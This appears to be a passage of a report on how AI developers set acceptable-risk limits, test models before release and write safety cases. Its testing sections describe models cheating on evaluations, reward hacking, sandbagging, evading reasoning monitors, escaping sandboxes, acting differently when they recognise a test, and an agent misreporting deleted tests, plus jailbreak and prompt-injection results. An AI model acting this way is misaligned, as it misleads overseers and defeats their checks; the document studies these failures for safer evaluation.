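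Because the three companies' levels do not match, a model that one of them considers dangerous might count as ordinary at another. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes that developers agree on shared thresholds and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggests measuring progress mainly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A single number would make models easier to compare. But a model that predicts text well may or may not be good at hacking, and adding a misuse filter would not change its perplexity. Perplexity therefore tracks risk even less closely than the thresholds companies use now.

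### Risk tiers under the EU code

Under the EU's code of practice, signatory companies define measurable *risk tiers* for each severe danger, to connect a model's abilities to a judgement about risk. They must describe the tiers by what a model can do, and may add how the model tends to behave or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached, so that companies always know the next threshold. If tiers do not suit a danger, companies can use another kind of criterion.

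The company must also add a *safety margin*, which means acting before test results reach the level it considers dangerous. For example, if the company believes a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60 per cent of a set of tasks, it might set the limit at 45 per cent. The margin has to allow for abilities that the model gains after testing or that testers failed to draw out, and for safeguards that break or that users get around.

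The company may then proceed only if it judges each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and assess the risk again. In METR's (2025) template for companies following the code, a company compares its test results with the tiers and then checks whether its safeguards match the level of risk.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, partly to comply with the code. The framework has three tiers for most dangers, and Tiers 2 and 3 for cyber-attacks closely follow the wording of High and Critical. As its example of a safety margin, OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would invalidate that reasoning, which lets a later reviewer check whether any of those changes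 has happened.

The document covers smaller disasters than the *Preparedness Framework*, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also includes harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, which OpenAI had left out of that framework. But OpenAI is still working out how to assess that danger before release, and none of the tiers includes a probability of harm. The highest cyber tier, Tier 3, uses a description that GPT-6 Astra meets under the *Preparedness Framework*. To comply with the code, OpenAI would therefore need to add a fourth tier or justify using a different criterion.

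The code therefore makes a company explain its decision, but the company still chooses how much risk to accept.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Older industries have put numbers on acceptable risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour.

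Aviation regulators worked out this limit from accident records. Serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about a hundred possible failures that could be catastrophic and divided this rate equally among them, so each was allowed to happen no more than once per billion hours.

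Test flights could never confirm such a low rate. If a system runs for *N* hours without failing, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*N* per hour. Showing that a failure happens less than once per billion hours would therefore take about three billion hours without one, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single plane.

Engineers instead calculate the rate from the plane's parts. If a pump fails once every 100,000 hours, and a separate backup pump fails equally often, both will fail in the same hour about once every ten billion hours. This works because manufacturers have long records of how often pumps fail and one failure does not make the other more likely. A wrong assumption can make the result wrong. Boeing rated a malfunction in the 737 MAX's flight-control software as less than catastrophic because it expected pilots to correct it within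 seconds. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Nuclear regulators use *core damage frequency*, the estimated chance per year that a reactor's fuel overheats and suffers serious damage. The American benchmark is 1 in 10,000, and international guidance suggests 1 in 100,000 for new plants. Analysts begin with an event such as a power cut and trace what happens if each safety system works or fails. They take the failure rates, such as how often an emergency generator fails to start, from plant records.

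Experience provides a check on these estimates. Commercial power reactors have run for a combined 20,000 years or so, and five have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is a rate of about 1 in 4,000 per reactor per year, worse than the American benchmark, although these were older designs and Chernobyl's was never built to American standards.

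Britain's nuclear regulator also has a middle zone. Ziosi and colleagues report that it treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding protection until the cost of adding more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

AI developers have little failure data of this kind. Catastrophes involving AI are too rare to give a rate, and a model may be obsolete before anyone has collected a useful record of its faults. Failures are also not independent, because somebody who finds a way round a filter can publish it, and the filter may then fail for every user at once. OpenAI aims to make safety arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power only in the long term, because each new level of ability brings complexity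 that nobody had predicted.

### An example with invented numbers

Even without good data, a calculation can show what a decision depends on. For an attack that a model might make easier:

added risk per year = attempts per year × (success rate with the model − success rate without it)

Suppose that fifty groups a year try to make a particular weapon, and that access to the model raises each group's chance of success from 0.001 per cent to 0.003 per cent. The added risk is 50 × 0.002 per cent, or 1 in 1,000 a year. The developer then introduces a safeguard that prevents 95 per cent of the groups from using the model this way, leaving their chance of success at 0.001 per cent. That reduces the added risk to 1 in 20,000 a year, which meets a limit of 1 in 10,000.

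Now suppose the testers underestimated the model, and the success rate with it is really 0.009 per cent.

| Success rate with the model | Added risk without the safeguard | Added risk with the safeguard | Limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% (estimate) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | Met |
| 0.009% (true value) | 1 in 250 | 1 in 5,000 | Missed |

The verdict changes once the success rate with the model goes above 0.005 per cent. No experiment could measure such a low rate directly, since researchers would need about 60,000 failed attempts in a row to show that the true rate was lower. They have to infer it from how well the model helps with separate parts of the task, so their estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

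The formula also assumes that the model does not lead more people to try. If the number of attempts doubled to 100, the added risk before safeguards would be 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 1,000, even with the original success rates. The groups that get past the safeguard may also be the most skilled, in which case stopping 95 per cent of attempts would remove less than 95 per cent of the risk.

### Absolute risk, added risk and benefit

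The example used a limit on added risk, which AI companies usually call *marginal risk*. A reviewer could instead limit the absolute risk, or weigh the risk against the model's benefits.

Aviation and nuclear regulators limit absolute risk because that is the risk the public faces. This works well for them, since almost all the danger of a reactor accident comes from the reactor. In the weapons example, however, the risk was already 1 in 2,000 a year without the model, so an absolute limit of 1 in 10,000 would rule out every model, including one that gave attackers no help. The absolute standard makes more sense for unauthorised action by the model itself. A model that is never run cannot break into anyone's computers, so the whole risk comes from the decision to run it.

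Many AI developers prefer to judge misuse by how much risk a model adds, arguing that withholding it does not prevent harm that people could cause anyway. The result depends on the baseline they choose. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies variously compare a model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. OpenAI's High level for weapons uses the tools available in 2021 as a fixed baseline.

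But OpenAI may also reduce its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other company. Fortune (2025) reported this as a willingness to consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival already had, which fairly describes where the clause could lead but omits the conditions.

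When each model is compared only with the one before it, the total added risk can exceed the limit even though every model meets it. If a company releases ten models and each adds a risk of 1 in 20,000, every model meets the limit of 1 in 10,000, but together they add 1 in 2,000, five times the limit. Comparing models with those of competitors can have the same effect across the industry, because once one company has raised the risk, the next can match it and claim to have added nothing. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones, but their rule prevents this drift if each new system has to match the safest already in use.

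The argument for weighing a model's benefits is that withholding it can also lead to deaths. Drug regulators approve medicines with serious side effects if the medicines help patients enough. Ziosi and colleagues note that Meta and Anthropic have both referred to benefits in their frameworks. OpenAI expected GPT-6 Astra's safeguards to hinder some legitimate work, including defending computer systems.

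A model can meet this standard and still exceed a fixed limit on risk. If the weapon in the example would kill 100,000 people, an added risk of 1 in 5,000 a year means 20 expected deaths a year. A company could argue that its model would save more lives than that by speeding up medical research. But its estimates of both the research benefits and the terrorism risk would be guesses, and it would earn money from the benefits while strangers bore most of the risk. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions where safety is critical, uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to quantify.

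The most defensible standard for misuse is a limit on how much risk all of a company's models together add, measured from a fixed date. For unauthorised action, the most defensible standard is an absolute limit on risk. Benefits can justify preferring one acceptable option over another, such as a wider release with strong monitoring over a narrow one. But they are a poor reason to accept a risk above the limit, because a company hoping to release a model can always find more benefits.

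### When the estimate is too uncertain

When the plausible estimates fall on both sides of the limit, as they do in the example, a reviewer should assume the worse case until there is evidence against it. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra when it announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical abilities, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had them. Anthropic had taken a similar approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

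The reviewer can then work backwards from the worse case to find what would make the model acceptable. At a success rate of 0.009 per cent, the safeguard would have to stop 97.5 per cent of attempts instead of 95 per cent, or the company would have to restrict access so that only 25 of the 50 groups could try to use the model. Either change would reduce the added risk to 1 in 10,000, which is exactly the limit. If the company can do neither, or cannot show that the change works, the reviewer should hold the release.

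A pessimistic enough assumption would block any model, so reviewers can agree on the pessimistic case before they see the results, for instance by asking outside experts for the highest success rate they consider realistic. If the experts' answers differ by a factor of a thousand, reviewers learn very little from comparing an estimate with a limit. They would do better to look for a decision that would turn out tolerably whichever answer is right, such as a small release that the company can reverse.

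Any approval should state the figure that would reopen the decision. In the example, any later test pointing to a success rate above 0.005 per cent would reopen it.

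## Testing the model before the decision

A reviewer applying a risk limit needs estimates to compare with it, and before release most of these come from four kinds of test. *Capability tests* measure whether a model can do something dangerous, and *uplift trials* measure how much better people do with its help. *Safeguard tests* measure how easily attackers get past its protections, and *alignment assessments* measure whether it stays within its instructions. In the weapons example, capability tests and uplift trials would help estimate the success rate with the model, and safeguard tests would help estimate the share of groups that the safeguard stops. Alignment assessments help assess the risk of unauthorised action by the model, which that calculation left out.

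### Tests of dangerous capability

In a capability test, researchers give the model tasks with known answers and count how many it completes. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test, for instance, covers 1,829 already published security flaws. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, found 89.6 per cent of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3 per cent with its safeguards switched off.

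This result shows that the model can find the kinds of flaws people have found before. It leaves open how many unknown flaws the model would find in, say, a hospital's network, and whether the model could use them in an attack. Because the flaws were public, the training data may have included some of the answers.

Capability tests are most informative when a model fails. If a model cannot find known flaws even with good tools and plenty of time, it is very unlikely to break into a well-defended network, and reviewers can rule that danger out. If it succeeds, the danger is possible but not proven, and reviewers need a harder test or another kind of evidence.

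Knowing why a model failed a test can be more useful than knowing its score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 judges that the model falls short of CB-2, the level for helping experts create new weapons, partly because it shares several weaknesses that kept an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, below that level. A later reviewer can check whether those weaknesses remain.

### Elicitation

A model's score also depends on how hard the testers try to get a good one, which researchers call *elicitation*. Testers can write better prompts, give the model suitable tools, let it work longer, allow several attempts, or train it further on similar tasks.

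Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, because testers count failures caused by a clumsy prompt or a missing tool as a lack of ability. Suppose a model produces a working attack in 20 per cent of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt per task will report a 20 per cent success rate, but an attacker who can see whether an attack has worked may try ten times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent.

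Refusals can also hide a model's abilities, because a model trained to decline dangerous requests may fail a weapons test it could otherwise pass. Anthropic therefore used a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 5.5, with less safety training, to measure how well the model could run a simulated influence campaign.

A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi raises this worry about OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, whose results fell slightly on some biological tests. He has no direct evidence of sandbagging, and scores can fall for many other reasons.

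A reviewer can check for weak elicitation by asking how the score changed as the testers put in more effort. If the score was still climbing when time ran out, it is only a lower limit on what the model can do. A large jump in the score after a small change to the prompt also suggests weak elicitation, as do many refusals among the failures. The remedy is to give testers at least the tools, time and number of attempts that a serious attacker would have. Five of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison do not commit the company to drawing out a model's full ability.

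### Trials with people

A model can do well on a test and still be little help to a novice. In an uplift trial, researchers give the model to some participants and compare their results with those of people who work without it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

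The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was finishing all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). The first rate is 0.79 times the second, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

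Nine successes are too few to choose between those possibilities. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but the work proved much harder than they and their advisers expected. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 per cent.

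Other results suggest the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered in advance.

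The participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. Each had four hours of training in using AI, but 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The bigger limitation now is the age of the models. Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. On the four-month doubling trend, task length grew about sixteenfold between August 2025 and December 2026, though this does not show how much more the models would help in a laboratory. Newer models may have stopped suggesting wrong sequences, but novices may still be just as clumsy at the physical work. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate,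 and a reviewer should not use them to clear a current model.

The remedy is to repeat the trial with new models, but the laboratory work takes eight weeks, and some companies replace their newest model sooner than that. A developer could keep a trial running and add participants whenever it finishes a model.

Developers also run quicker exercises. Anthropic gave expert teams 16 hours with Mythos 5.2 to work on a problem involving either rare earths or bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. In results quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how new some ideas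 were.

These exercises cover current models and skilled users, both of which the 2025 trial lacked. But graders and participants had to guess what would have happened without the model. A reviewer can ask for a comparison group, even a small one, and ask what result would have changed the company's decision. thezvi complains that Anthropic does not make clear what score would have put Mythos 5.2 over the CB-2 threshold.

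### Attacks on the safeguards

In a safeguard test, the developer gives attackers the model with its safeguards on and a list of things it must not help with. The main results are the share of attacks that succeed and the worst breach anyone finds. Testers also need to count the harmless requests the safeguards block, because a filter that blocks everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

It helps to test each layer of protection separately. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, the model refused malicious requests less often than the models it was compared with. The finished product may still be safe, but it relies more on those safeguards, so a reviewer would want particularly good evidence that they work.

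Changes in the number of blocked requests are harder to interpret. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2, the more restricted version of Mythos 5.2, blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new version's safeguards are just as robust, which is possible if the blocks it removed were mostly false alarms. Testers would have to run the same attacks on both versions to find out.

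Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Opus 5.5. The strength of that result depends on how much effort the attackers made. A reviewer should ask how many hours they worked, how skilled they were and whether they could change their approach after each failure. If the report includes none of this information, the developer can bring in new attackers, pay them for each breach they find and continue testing after release.

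A low rate of successful attacks can also be misleading. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page. The testing company Gray Swan ran 15 such attacks on different models and put the probability of compromise at 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent for an NVIDIA model, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. If 2.3 per cent were the chance for each independent attempt, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Developers therefore also need to test whether they would notice failed attempts and block the attacker before one succeeds.

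Results for one model do not carry over to the next. According to thezvi, OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. If a developer relies on its previous model's safeguard results, the reviewer should ask it to rerun the tests on the final version of the new model.

### Whether the model stays within its instructions

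In an alignment assessment, testers put the model in situations where breaking a rule would help it finish its task, such as when it meets a warning or lacks a permission. They count how often it breaks the rule. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists tests of whether its models get around restrictions, mislead users about obstacles, take destructive actions, or follow unauthorised requests from other AI agents.

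This kind of evidence stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" (giving up when a task gets difficult). Astra did better on laziness than earlier models. Reviewers need results on both, since a model that never tries anything difficult will seldom exceed its permissions.

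Mythos 5.2 did well in a similar test. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to contain the model, and most of the tasks could not be solved from inside it. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

A fixed set of tests covers only the failures that somebody has thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use, although it had already been through the company's existing tests. OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on what it had seen.

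Records of real use can reveal such failures and show how common they are. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports on 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. Severe cases of evading monitoring and of misreporting success each occurred in about 2 per cent of sessions. One agent said it had converted a set of software tests when it had deleted one it could not convert.

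OpenAI also uses *auditor agents*, AI systems that search for misbehaviour and change the task after each attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data. These audits can prove that a failure is possible, but they can't measure how often it will happen, because the auditor looks for the worst cases instead of sampling ordinary ones.

A fall in visible misbehaviour can be hard to interpret. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured by how obvious this was, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that it had learned to hide them. OpenAI has since reported that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning. When faults become rare,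 a reviewer should check whether different kinds of evidence, such as transcripts, internal use and audits, show the same improvement. METR thinks outsiders need deep access to a company's internal systems to determine whether faults are rarer or better hidden.

### What a test with no failures can establish

The most dangerous failures may be too rare to appear in a test. As with test flights, *n* trials without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate as high as about 3/*n*. This is because, if a model fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*.

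| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true failure rate could be far below these limits, or even zero. But a developer that has run 3,000 clean trials and expects a million sessions a day cannot rule out 1,000 failures a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does, since a thousand deleted databases would be far worse than a thousand misleading status reports.

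The rule also holds only if the trials resemble real use and each one provides new information. If the 3,000 trials were 30 scenarios repeated 100 times, and every repeat came out the same way, the developer would have only 30 independent results and the limit would be about 10 per cent. Missed failures raise the limit too. If the grader catches only half of them, the limit doubles, so 3,000 clean trials would rule out only failure rates above 0.2 per cent.

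A reviewer should be suspicious of a report of "no failures observed" that omits the number of trials, how varied they were and how many failures the grader would have caught. Testers can measure how many the grader catches by adding known failures to the records and counting how many it finds. Running more varied trials will lower the highest failure rate that is still plausible when no failures are observed. For severe failures that are too rare to test for, a developer also needs safeguards that contain the damage and a release small enough to monitor.

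### Cheating

A test score is useful only if the model got it by doing the task. This mattered in June 2026, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol to find its *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. It counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

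| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Scoring cheating as failure may understate what the model can do honestly, and scoring it as success may overstate it. Leaving those cases out avoids both errors, but it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

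METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. The test that should have informed this judgement contributed very little to it, and METR relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress.

Newer models differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan measured *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a gap in the scoring instead of doing the work. Across 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, UA.News reports.

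When an estimate changes a lot after the scoring rule changes, as METR's did, a reviewer knows that cheating has spoiled the measurement. The developer should report every version of the result, repair the faulty tasks and have people read the records. Reading the records can be harder than it sounds. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes checking solutions that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. Fable 5.2's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported what its code did.

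### Tests that have become too easy

Once a model solves nearly everything in a test, the test can no longer measure how far the model's abilities exceed it or how much better the next model is. Researchers call such a test *saturated*. It can still show that a weaker model lacks a dangerous ability.

Mythos 5.2 has reached this point on several tests. thezvi calls ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, essentially saturated. METR reported that the model nearly saturated one of Anthropic's internal long tasks, of which earlier models had solved between half and three-quarters. On ExploitGym, another hacking test, it solved 341 of 869 problems, or 39 per cent. Some of the unsolved problems have no solution, so there is less room for improvement than the score suggests.

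METR's shortage of long tasks also limited its test of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. An estimate of 270 hours is therefore far longer than the longest task in the set. Longer tasks are expensive partly because testers have to time people doing them. If three specialists each attempted 20 month-long tasks, the developer would pay for five years of work before testing any model.

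Near-maximum scores from several models in a row are a sign that a test is saturated, as is a confidence interval with no useful upper end. The developer can write harder problems or use work that people have done but not published. Anthropic has a set of research tasks that each represent about a month of unpublished academic work, but Mythos 5.2 already solves a clear majority of them. Until harder tests exist, reviewers should take a saturated test to mean that the model may have the dangerous ability, and rely more on trials with people and on evidence from real work.

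### Models that recognise a test

A test is misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Researchers look for this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in the model's written reasoning, or use tools that detect related patterns in its internal activity.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported an evaluation awareness rate of 20.6 per cent in experimental OpenAI models trained by reinforcement learning, compared with 1 to 2 per cent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 (*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, 2025). Because the models come from different companies, the figures do not show how much awareness rose within a single training run.

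Evaluation awareness has continued to rise in newer models. Anthropic examined records of its automated behaviour tests for cases where a model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) puts the share of such cases at 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. OpenAI saw more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that awareness is also much higher in Google's new model.

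How often a model recognises a test does not show how much that recognition changes its behaviour. cheema criticises Anthropic for not reporting the size or even the direction of the effect. The fear is that models behave better when they think they are being watched, and peralice's experiment supports it. In a task that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut, Fable 5.2 took it in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. For Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used a single task for this comparison and calls the findings very tentative.

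OpenAI's researchers found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of the test cases and 5 to 23 per cent of the real ones.

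The explanation may be that the models misidentified the test's purpose. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent when they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated the genuine warning as a trick. In a separate experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test did. This could also explain peralice's result, because the added line revealed what the benchmark measured. However, the test cases only approximately matched real ones, and six models are a small sample.

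Since the error can go either way, a reviewer cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. The clearest sign of the error is a difference in behaviour between two runs that are identical except for a cue that the model is being tested. A gap between test results and behaviour in real use is also a sign. Remarks about testing in a model's reasoning are a useful warning, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so a lack of such remarks is only weak reassurance. For the same reason, Hobbhahn warns that attempts to reduce awareness may only make it less visible.

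One remedy is to suppress the model's internal signs of awareness that it is being tested and run the test again. Hobbhahn reports that when Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more. The method gives a reviewer some idea of how much the awareness had improved the model's original results. Suppressing those signs could also disturb other parts of the model's behaviour, so the second result is not necessarily accurate.

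Developers can also make tests more realistic by building them from real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes taking recent conversations, removing identifying details, and letting a new model continue from the same point. OpenAI tried a similar method with about 100,000 public conversations. It had five models write new final replies, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of failure with its best estimates from private use. Public conversations would let outsiders run such a test, but they may be too old to reflect how people use AI now.

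Realistic tests are harder to build for agents, because testers have to simulate the replies from the agent's tools, and a capable model may notice inconsistencies. OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so developers have to keep improving their tests and comparing the results with real behaviour. In OpenAI's own comparison, models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use. A reviewer could therefore still use such a test to judge whether a new model is better than the last, but not to show that its failure rate is below a fixed limit.

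## Writing and challenging the safety case

A *safety case* is a written explanation of why the test results, the safeguards and the planned use together keep the risk within the limit. Reviewers need it because test results alone are not enough to decide whether to approve a release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

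Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Before that, operators mostly followed detailed rules and inspectors checked that they had. A safety case requires the operator to work out what could go wrong on its own platform and justify its precautions. This approach suits AI because regulators do not yet know enough to write detailed rules. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposes that developers should be able to explain why their systems do not pose unacceptable risk. A developer that cannot do so would have to hold the release, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

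### A small case and how to attack it

A safety case starts with a top claim that the system is safe for a specific use. "The model is safe" is too vague to test, because the risk depends on which tools the model has and who uses it. The top claim is supported by sub-claims that should together establish it. Each sub-claim needs evidence, and the developer has to state its assumptions and what would defeat the claim.

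Suppose a company wants to offer a chat model on its website, with a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. The company uses the invented figures from the earlier risk calculation: fifty groups a year try to make a weapon, and the limit on added risk is 1 in 10,000 a year. Its top claim is that the added risk will stay within that limit if it offers this version of the model for six months, with the filter on and no outside tools.

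| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter, the model raises a group's chance of success from 0.001% to no more than 0.003% | Capability tests and an uplift trial | Testers drew out the model's full ability | A later test pointing above 0.005% |
| The filter stops at least 95% of groups | Attacks by hired testers | Real attackers are no more skilled or patient than the testers | A published jailbreak that works reliably |
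| Nobody can use the model without the filter | A security audit covering every route to the model | Staff and business partners follow the access rules | Theft of the model, or a partner with unfiltered access |

A reviewer can begin by asking whether the sub-claims, if all true, would establish the top claim. Here they would not, because the calculation also depends on the figure of fifty groups, which nothing in the table supports. If the service attracted more than a hundred groups, the added risk could exceed the limit even if every sub-claim were true.

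The evidence may also be too weak to support the claim. Suppose the testers got 5 per cent of their forbidden requests past the filter. This doesn't show that the filter stops 95 per cent of *groups*, as the company claimed, because a group can ask more than once. If each request has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, about 64 per cent of groups that make 20 requests will succeed at least once. The added risk would then be about 1 in 1,600. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since one answer is rarely enough to build a weapon, but the company would have to make that argument explicitly.

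The company might respond by closing an account after two blocked requests. Just under 10 per cent of groups would then get a request through before losing their account, which would bring the added risk back to slightly below the limit. This works only if groups cannot open a second account, so the reviewer would ask for evidence of that next.

The philosopher John Pollock named two ways to defeat an argument, *rebutting* and *undercutting*. A working jailbreak rebuts the claim that the filter holds. The confusion between requests and groups undercuts the evidence, because the test result is correct but does not support the claim. Reviewers can easily miss an undercutting problem because no test has failed.

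### Inability, safeguards and trust

Developers can argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, or that the model will not try to cause one. *Safety Cases* (Joshua Clymer and colleagues, 2024) sets out these arguments and adds a fourth for the future, in which developers defer to AI advisers that they have good reason to believe.

The simplest safety argument is that the model is unable to cause the harm. If a model cannot help to make a new weapon, it does not matter whether its filter works. Anthropic relied partly on this argument when it judged that Opus 5.5 fell short of the CB-2 level. But the argument weakens as models improve, and a developer can lose it before a model becomes dangerous, because a test supports a claim of inability only while the model keeps failing it. In August 2026 Anthropic still judged that its models were below its threshold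 for automated research, but with less confidence than before. According to a news report on Webull, a trading platform, this was because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate.

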